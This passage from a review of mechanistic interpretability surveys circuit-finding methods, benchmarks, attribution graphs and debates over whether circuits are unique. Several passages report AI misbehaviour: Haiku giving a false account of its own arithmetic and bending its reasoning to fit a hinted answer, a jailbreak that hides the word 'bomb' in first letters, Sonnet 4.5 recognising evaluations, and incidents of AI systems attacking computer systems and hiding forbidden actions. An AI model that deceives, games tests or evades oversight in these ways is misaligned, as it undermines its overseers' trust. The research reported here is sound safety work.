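The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that controls how sharp the choice is. The second line stretches the range slightly and cuts off both ends. An S of 0.05 therefore gives a Z of exactly 0, an S of 0.95 gives exactly 1, and an S of 0.5 gives 0.5. Raising θ makes Z = 1 more likely and lowering it makes Z = 0 more likely. Because Z also takes values in between, a small change in θ can produce a small change in the output, and gradient descent has something to follow. Training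 minimises

average error on the task + λ × expected share of switches that are not zero

A larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

Cao and colleagues called this subnetwork probing, because they wanted a better probe. They attached a small classifier to the language model BERT and searched for a subset of BERT's weights that could perform a grammatical task. The subnetwork scored 86.9% at working out which word depends on which in a sentence, compared with 76.7% for a conventional probe. When they replaced all of BERT's weights with random ones, the subnetwork scored 39.8% and the probe 42.8%. Subnetwork probing therefore found more in the trained model without learning more of the task by itself.

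Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to circuits by dropping the classifier, training on the KL divergence, and switching activations to their corrupted values instead of setting weights to zero. The adapted version came close to ACDC in recovering known circuits. But it could improve its score somewhat even in a network with scrambled weights, so it may be more likely to find circuits that aren't there.

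#### Edge Pruning

Subnetwork probing switches off weights or whole parts. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced, gives every edge its own switch. During training, an edge with Z = 0.7 carries 70% of the clean activation and 30% of the corrupted one. The loss is

KL divergence + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

where s is the share of edges removed so far and t is a target that rises during training. The method also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ as it goes, so that the pressure increases while s is short of the target. Each part has an additional switch that can turn off all its outgoing edges at once. Without these, training had trouble reaching very small circuits. At the end, the method rounds every switch to 0 or 1.

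Edge Pruning needs a lot of memory because it has to store the output of each earlier component separately. The residual stream is normally a single running sum of these outputs, but in Edge Pruning each component reads a different mixture of clean and corrupted activations.

On a version of the Mary and John task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit with 1.2% of GPT-2 small's edges that was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the circuits on prompts they had not used in the search, which earlier studies had not done.

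They also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges, over a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small. It had to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They searched for one circuit with prompts that contained only instructions and another with prompts that contained three worked examples:

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
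|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges common to both | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

The large overlap suggests that the model does the task in much the same way for both kinds of prompt. However, the circuits' accuracy slightly overstates how closely they match the full model. On the prompts used to find them, each circuit gave a different answer from the model about one time in ten, so some of their right answers were to questions the model got wrong.

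### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Each group tests its own algorithm on its own prompts, so Mueller and colleagues built MIB, a benchmark that compares the algorithms under the same conditions. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks are the Mary and John task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. Each model is tested only on the tasks it can do, which gives 11 combinations of model and task. The table shows the benchmark's CMD score, which measures how far circuits of many sizes are from the full model, where 0 is best. The last column averages the published scores over all 11 combinations.

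| Method | Names task, GPT-2 small | Names task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | too much memory |

In MIB's comparison, gradient estimates did best overall, with EAP-IG first. Its lead over plain EAP was very small on CMD but large on CPR, which rewards circuits for performing well (averages of 1.56 and 0.93). The learned mask, Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling (UGS), tied with EAP-IG on one combination, nearly tied on another, and was clearly worse on the third. The comparison did not include ACDC or Edge Pruning, so it does not show which family is best.

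EAP approximates exact patching, yet exact patching did much worse than EAP on Qwen. The smaller number of prompts mentioned earlier may be one reason. Mueller and colleagues also note that exact patching measures each edge separately, and the effect of removing many edges together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Even perfect measurements of single edges can therefore produce a bad circuit.

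The replacement value affected CMD more than the choice between EAP and EAP-IG did. When EAP used average activations instead of corrupted ones, its average error rose from 0.08 to 0.19. This is partly because the benchmark tests circuits with corrupted activations, so methods that search with them have an advantage.

#### The 2025 shared task

Three teams entered a total of eight methods in the circuit-finding track of the 2025 competition that used MIB. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the best results came from combining or cleaning up existing methods:

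- Mondorf and colleagues used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, then averaged the result with three gradient methods. This raised CPR on the Mary and John task from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43 in GPT-2 small, and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen.
- Nikankin and colleagues recalculated EAP-IG's scores on resampled sets of prompts. They discarded edges that helped in some samples and hurt in others, and chose among the rest by integer programming, a standard way to solve yes-or-no selection problems. Their CMD scores were among the best on most combinations, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama the error was 0.45, compared with EAP-IG's 0.14.
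- Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. This worked in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but not on the same task in Qwen, where it was 0.57.

The best CMD scores on the Mary and John task were already close to zero, so the teams had little room to improve them. They had more room on the harder science questions, where the best score in Llama was 0.18, but none of the teams reported a result for those questions.

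### One search policy for many behaviours

All these algorithms start from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* instead trains a single agent to search for circuits in GPT-2 small and reuses that agent across behaviours. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its policy (the rule it uses to choose them) to earn more reward.

The search begins with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step, the agent can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the remaining edges out of one part, or stop. One forward pass then measures the faithfulness f of what is left. The reward is the change in

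w(1 − k/3000) − λ · max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left and τ is now the target faithfulness. The first term rewards removing edges. The second is zero while the circuit meets the target, and λ is large enough that falling short is seldom worthwhile.

The agent trained on twelve behaviours, four variants each of the Mary and John task, greater-than and Python documentation. It then searched for the circuits behind seven behaviours it had not seen. Without further training, it found a circuit of 628 edges for gendered pronouns with a faithfulness of 0.997, and one of 1,175 edges for a simple syllogism with a faithfulness of 0.826. A short round of extra training on the syllogism reduced that circuit to 290 edges and raised its faithfulness to 0.92.

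Agents that learned each of the seven behaviours from scratch trained more than twice as long, yet their circuits were typically 1.65 times as large, so some of the skill carries over. The agent also does more than copy EAP-IG's ranking. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would be left out of a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score alone, and deleting those edges reduced faithfulness for nine of ten behaviours.

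But it can find only edges that are among the first 3,000. The study had to leave out induction, because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required a starting set of about 16,000 edges, half the model's total.

### A common toolkit

Most of these methods came with their own code and file formats. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) brings thirteen of them together in a library called CircuitKIT. The library stores every circuit in the same format, so a researcher can compare circuits found by different methods and run the same six tests on each. The tests include faithfulness under different ablations, stability across samples of prompts, and comparison with random circuits of equal size. The library can also use a circuit to prune, compress or retrain a model.

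The default method is EAP-IG. Six of the thirteen algorithms have worked across the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Seth and colleagues have validated the other seven only on the Mary and John task in GPT-2.

The CircuitKIT paper argues that the need for corrupted prompts is a major obstacle to studying new behaviours. Gradient methods compare activations position by position, so the clean and corrupted prompts must have the same number of tokens and differ in the right way. This is easy with names in a template but difficult with ordinary questions. CircuitKIT can create corrupted prompts, for example by swapping a name for another of the same type, and it checks a dataset for problems before the search starts. It also includes two methods that need only clean prompts: IBCircuit, which learns a mask, and CD-T, which splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and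 follows both forward through the model.

### Compute, circuit size and what the searches miss

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on the 30-template Mary and John task. Each method ran on one Nvidia H100 processor and had to remove about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges. A lower KL divergence means a more faithful circuit.

| Method | Time, 200 prompts | KL divergence | Time, 100,000 prompts | KL divergence |
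|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so the circuits from ACDC and EAP were of little use at this size. Edge Pruning takes a fixed number of training steps, so extra prompts hardly slow it down. Edge Pruning's developers ran the comparison themselves and used EAP, not the more accurate EAP-IG. Edge Pruning also needs a lot of compute on large models, since finding the CodeLlama circuits required 32 H100s.

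*MechRL* compares ACDC, EAP-IG and its own agent by the number of edges each needs to reach a faithfulness of 0.9:

| Behaviour | ACDC | ACDC's forward passes | EAP-IG | MechRL's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 4,155 | 100 | 390 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 |
| Mary and John | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Python documentation | 502 | 19,940 | 2,000 | 725 (reached 0.89) |
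| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | not reached | 290 |
| Capital of a country | not reached | 5,171 | not reached | 650 (reached 0.89) |

EAP-IG finds a circuit almost as small as ACDC's with very little computation when a few edges account for most of the behaviour, as in the greater-than task. Its ranking of edges is much less useful when the behaviour is spread across more of them. On the capitals task, ACDC's best circuit reached only 0.72.

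The agent needs about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, while ACDC averages roughly 8,300 over the ten behaviours in the study. But training the agent took about 600,000 passes, so it would have to search for around a hundred circuits before it saved any computation. That estimate assumes no extra training, and the circuits in the table for behaviours outside the training set each needed about 40,000 further passes, more than ACDC used on any of those behaviours.

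Researchers increasingly use gradient estimates to narrow the search and a slower method to finish it. Syed and colleagues proposed this for ACDC, Mondorf and colleagues did it with Edge Pruning, and MechRL's agent depends on it. But if the gradient estimate wrongly discards an edge, the slower method may never evaluate it.

Backup parts are a problem for all three families. In the max(a, b) example, exact patching of single edges gives both inputs a score of zero, so a ranking based on accurate scores would drop both. ACDC keeps whichever it tests last. With a learned mask, keeping the second input adds to the size penalty without improving the predictions, so training favours keeping only one. This happens because the goal of the search is the smallest faithful circuit, not a complete one. Researchers who also want the backup heads have to look for them separately, for instance by removing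 the main heads and searching again.

Even a very small share of a large model can be too much to read. Bhaskar and colleagues removed more than 99.9% of CodeLlama's edges but could examine only a small region of what remained.

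## Tracing single answers in deployed models

The search algorithms described so far look for one circuit that covers a whole set of prompts, and the researcher must choose the behaviour and prepare the prompts in advance. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a method that starts from a single answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led a model to one token on one prompt. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time, and was far more capable than the GPT-2 models in which researchers had found most earlier circuits.

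### How to build an attribution graph

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Like an ordinary transcoder, it imitates MLP blocks with sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a(ℓ) and the imitated MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

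ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

JumpReLU turns values below a threshold into zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty

λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

Here dᵢ is everything that feature i writes, joined into one long vector, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty roughly counts active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

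A cross-layer transcoder makes the graphs shorter because its features can write to many layers. Models often amplify the same concept over several layers, and it can represent the whole chain as one feature. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

The second step is to run the model with the transcoder's output in place of every MLP block's. In an 18-layer test model, this "replacement model" predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues included only cases where the original was correct with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the figure. The models' predictions differ partly because errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them.

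The replacement model gives a different answer too often to be a reliable guide to the original, so the third step corrects it for the prompt under study. The researchers add an error term to each MLP output, equal to the transcoder's error there. They also freeze the attention weights and the numbers that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run. The error terms guarantee that the corrected model's output on this prompt is identical to the original's, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

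The fourth step is to calculate the edges. Once the attention weights are frozen, the only nonlinear operation left is each feature's threshold. The direct effect of feature s on a later feature t is therefore

effect of s on t = a_s × w_st

where w_st adds up the direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The effects on a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5. It contributes 2. If other features contribute 1.5 and error terms 0.5, the total is 4, and "Texas" accounts for half of it. The prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible next tokens are also nodes in the graph. Error terms have no incoming edges, so tracing stops when it reaches one.

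Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the fifth step is to prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each edge and divide it by the total entering the same node, which gives a matrix A of shares. The influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

If "Dallas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Austin", this path adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the influence of "Dallas" on "Austin". Pruning the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the answer typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes. People label the features by reading passages that activate them, and group features with similar roles by hand.

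The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The last step is to change groups of features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer respond as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found both a two-step path in the graph, from Dallas to Texas and then to its capital, and a memorised association between Dallas and Austin. In the two-step path, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote saying a capital. Both groups promote "say Austin". The memorised association appears as direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

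Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step path by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave completions that were not capitals.

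In the most convincing test, the researchers changed the intermediate step without changing the prompt. They first traced the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain that result. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required stronger activations, so the features for those places may fit less naturally into this circuit.

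The effects on other features are weaker evidence than the effects on the answer. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees the direct effects that the graph predicts before that layer. They therefore rely most on the model's output. Some interventions also push activations far outside their normal range, which raises the earlier worry about activations that no text would cause. In another experiment, they had to activate the "synonym" features at six times their usual level to change a request for an antonym into one for a synonym.

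### An explanation that does not match the circuit

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

The attribution graph shows two parallel paths instead of that procedure. One estimates the size of the sum as roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the paths select 95. The same features appeared whether the prompt was just the sum or the question as the researchers had asked it.

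Interventions mostly supported this account. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the right tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The two paths seem real, though their details remain uncertain.

Haiku's explanation of how it adds can differ from the method it uses without being deceptive. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to add through one process during training and to imitate human explanations of addition through another.

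Another example is more worrying for anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning. The researchers gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot calculate that cosine directly. According to the graph, it divided the suggested 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at those answers. When the problem used a square root that Haiku could calculate, changing the suggestion did not change the result.

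### A trace of one answer and a circuit for a behaviour

An attribution graph supports a narrower claim than a circuit diagram, though the two can look alike. The Mary and John circuit is meant to explain GPT-2 small's behaviour on many sentences. The Dallas graph accounts for one token after one prompt, and its error terms and attention weights were calculated for that prompt alone. It cannot show how often Haiku uses the two-step path on similar questions.

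Traces of the same behaviour can differ considerably. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found similar circuits with many features that did not depend on the language. Of the 27 features in these shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. The team also studied rhyming couplets, and found features for a possible rhyme that were active before the model started the second line in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan its rhymes, or the transcoder did not capture some of the planned words.

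To study addition beyond single traces, Ameisen and colleagues recorded which features were active on each of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, kept those active on at least ten sums, and examined the connections between them. Most of these connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that was not about arithmetic. In one citation, it helped the model predict 1995 as the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. These results are much better evidence of a reusable mechanism than any single graph.

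The researchers also did not score their simplified diagrams for faithfulness, as one would a circuit. The diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that merely indicate that the prompt is about mathematics, so the diagrams would probably fail if run alone.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The figure is subjective, and their published examples come from the successes. They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

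One reason is the error terms. The Haiku transcoder's normalised reconstruction error, averaged over layers, was 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model. The effect on a graph can be larger than these averages, because a path often passes through several layers. In one graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the answer traced back through features to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% came from error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, 37% traced back to the prompt.

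The features can also interact differently from the parts of the model they replace. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders showed a chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the "Copenhagen" part to a few features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents how the original model works if that model contains the chain.

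Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely the corrected replacement matches the original model by making the same change in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the gap grew substantially over further layers. Short paths in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones. The graphs are still informative, since the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model.

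The most serious omission is attention. Freezing the attention weights keeps the effects between features linear, but the graph then shows what information moved between positions and not why the heads attended to those positions. This can lead to wrong conclusions about what features do, as a failed safety refusal shows. Researchers hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked Haiku for instructions. Haiku began to comply, and refused only after finishing its first sentence. The researchers then switched off features that mark the start of a new sentence. With attention frozen, the model refused directly, but when attention could respond to the change, the model continued to comply.

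Kamath and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, addressed this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A head's queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream, so one can split each into contributions from features. Their dot product then becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, and the largest terms suggest why the head attended where it did. Kamath and colleagues also split the graph's edges by attention head to show which heads carried the information.

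A graph of active features also does little to explain why something did not happen. In the bomb example, the graphs did not show why Haiku failed to refuse as soon as it had spelled out the word. Lindsey and colleagues had to look for weakly active refusal features and test them separately.

Training the transcoder is expensive, but studying each graph afterwards is fairly quick. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, the overall picture usually becomes clear within one or two hours, though testing it can take longer. Outside researchers can also build graphs for several open models using a public library, which Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

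### Why two laboratories changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025, it announced that it had given up this aim to work on problems whose solutions would directly help make advanced AI safe. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that near-complete understanding still seems far out of reach, but that partial understanding has already been useful.

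Much of their reasoning comes from their own work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. The team spent months improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, but could not say how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would allow them to do. They learned more by testing autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They now recommend choosing a "proxy task", a measurable problem on which success would be real evidence of progress towards a safety goal.

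Lindsey's team at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. The team found a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need a circuit to do this. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that this simple technique had worked better than more complex ones.

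Anthropic described a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

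Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the models than with disappointing methods. Developers have largely relied on reading models' output, including their written reasoning, to notice problems, but this may become less effective as models do more of their reasoning internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey also points to incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team has put considerable effort into finding out what led models to act this way.

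Some newer tools are much simpler than attribution graphs. The Jacobian lens, for instance, uses one linear map per layer to read out which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The lens might reveal "Texas" in the Dallas example, but would not by itself show how "Texas" leads to "Austin".

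### The case for full understanding

Neither team claims that full understanding is impossible. Nanda and colleagues say that ambitious reverse-engineering could still succeed with more time and that others should not abandon it. But Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda himself considers the most ambitious version of the project "probably dead".

One objection to the shift is that nobody can predict which basic research will matter. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its expected uses, and that asking for results within ten years discourages such research. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, so researchers should usually prefer them if they might be enough. The essay *The pragmatic interpretability trap* accepts that basic understanding is slow and uncertain work,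 and hard to defend when safety problems are urgent. But it calls the alternative, judging interpretability tools by a chosen safety measure, "quietly broken".

Others think full understanding is closer than the two laboratories believe. Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, without a transcoder and its errors, and use AI agents to run experiments on a large scale. Ameisen and colleagues agree that one can build attribution graphs from neurons, but in their tests, neurons did considerably worse than transcoder features on every measure. The tests included only neurons above an activation threshold, so they don't show how well a graph of all the neurons would work.

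A graph can also reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, whereas a proxy task requires researchers to know what they want to measure. Lindsey and colleagues had assumed that Haiku improvised its rhymes until they traced the word "rabbit" back to the end of the previous line and found that the model had planned it there. They also warned that failing to find a dangerous mechanism would be weak evidence that a model was safe, because their method could easily miss one. Simpler tools have the same weakness when they reveal only part of what a model is doing.

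## Whether a behaviour has only one circuit

Circuit researchers often write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if the model contained exactly one. Two properties would justify this. A circuit is unique if no other circuit passes the same tests. It is stable if a search returns it again when the data change slightly, for example when researchers replace a few prompts with similar ones.

A high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a circuit is unique or stable. In the max(a, b) example, a alone and b alone are both perfectly faithful, so neither circuit is unique. A search that always tries removing a first will return b every time, so its result is stable even though the circuit isn't unique. A unique circuit can also be unstable, because a small set of prompts may not be enough to find it reliably.

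Researchers usually measure stability with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 50, their index is 50/150, or 0.33.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the circuits in GPT-2 small, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built in many ways from simpler logic gates such as AND and OR, so one can ask which way the network uses and which neurons implement it.

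They searched in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every consistent way to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates.
- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down an algorithm made of logic gates and looked for groups of neurons that matched its intermediate steps. A match was perfect if copying the group's activations from one input to another always changed the output as the algorithm predicted.

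When they searched for circuits first, they found 85 perfect ones. Each had about 536 valid readings on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations. When they started from algorithms instead, they tried only two and found both in the network, with 159 perfect matches across the two.

A circuit can have so many readings because a neuron's activation can take many values, while a logic gate outputs only 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron computes A + B, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5. Each reading is valid as long as the later neurons can be read in a way that is consistent with it.

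Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to about 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation.

#### The argument and the replies

The argument against uniqueness has four steps:

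1. Fix the behaviour and the kind of explanation wanted, which here is a set of logic gates located in particular neurons.
2. Accept any explanation that passes the field's tests perfectly.
3. Many explanations pass, and they conflict. Some attribute different algorithms to the network, and others place the same algorithm in different neurons.
4. Passing the tests therefore does not show that an explanation is the right one.

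One reply is that all four steps are correct but don't matter. If researchers want an explanation so they can predict or control a model, any explanation that lets them do this is good enough. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This reply works only if the competing explanations lead to the same predictions about whatever the researcher wants to predict, including the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

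Another reply is that the tests in step 2 are too weak. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. The completeness criterion described earlier has a similar effect, since only a and b together satisfy it for max(a, b). This narrows the choice of parts but doesn't settle how to interpret them.

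The result also may not apply to large models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so part of a network can easily match the whole by chance. Networks that had to compute several gates at once also had fewer explanations, although the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers were only three neurons wide, so this is only weak evidence about language models.

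### Resampling the prompts

In language models, researchers can't count all the valid circuits, but they can repeat a search and see whether the result changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this with EAP-IG, the gradient-based search method described earlier. They tested GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2 on the Mary and John task, subject-verb agreement and the greater-than task.

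They changed the prompts in three ways. For the bootstrap, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, so that each dataset repeated some prompts and omitted others. They also generated new prompts of the same kind, and paraphrased the prompts for two of the tasks. The table gives averages over models and tasks.

| Change to the prompts | Jaccard index between circuits | Share of prompts where circuit and model disagree |
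|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 edges with an index of 0.56 share about 72 edges. Resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than writing new prompts did, because a bootstrap dataset leaves out about a third of the original prompts and so behaves like a smaller sample.

The gradient estimates cause only part of the variation. When Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's exact effect in GPT-2 small, it still varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. With plain EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. A search averages these scores and keeps the edges above a cutoff, so a small change in an average can move an edge into or out of the circuit.

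The settings of the search mattered even more. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges and another found a circuit of 10. The versions differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in what they substituted for an ablated activation. The two circuits were almost equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, but they shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086).

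Many other circuits in the study were not faithful. In the same model, every version of the search produced circuits that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of Mary and John prompts. Unfaithful circuits can be expected to differ from one another, so their differences are little evidence of whether faithful ones would differ too. Méloux and colleagues also point out that instability does not prove that a behaviour has several valid circuits, since some of it may come from too few prompts or from errors in the estimates. They recommend reporting stability routinely, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap datasets is above 0.8.

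### Different circuits that do the same thing

If two searches return different circuits, the model may have two mechanisms, or the searches may have found two versions of the same one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tries to distinguish these possibilities. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to copy the target word. The researchers varied only word frequency, using four sets of prompts that ranged from rarer to more common words and a fifth that mixed them in natural proportions. They ran the ACDC search three times on each set in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

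At first, the models seemed to have separate circuits for rare and common words. In every model, two circuits for the same set of prompts overlapped slightly more than two circuits for different sets did. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words got 92% of the prompts with more common words right, while circuits found with more common words got only 72% of the prompts with rarer words right.

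But both kinds of overlap were low in that model, with Jaccard indices of 0.385 and 0.366, so even repeating the search on new prompts of the same kind changed most of the circuit. The researchers then tested whether the edges found with only one set of prompts were specialised for that set. They started with the edges shared by the circuits for all five sets and added the edges unique to one set. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that set and by 73 points on the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point. The extra edges therefore helped the model copy words in general.

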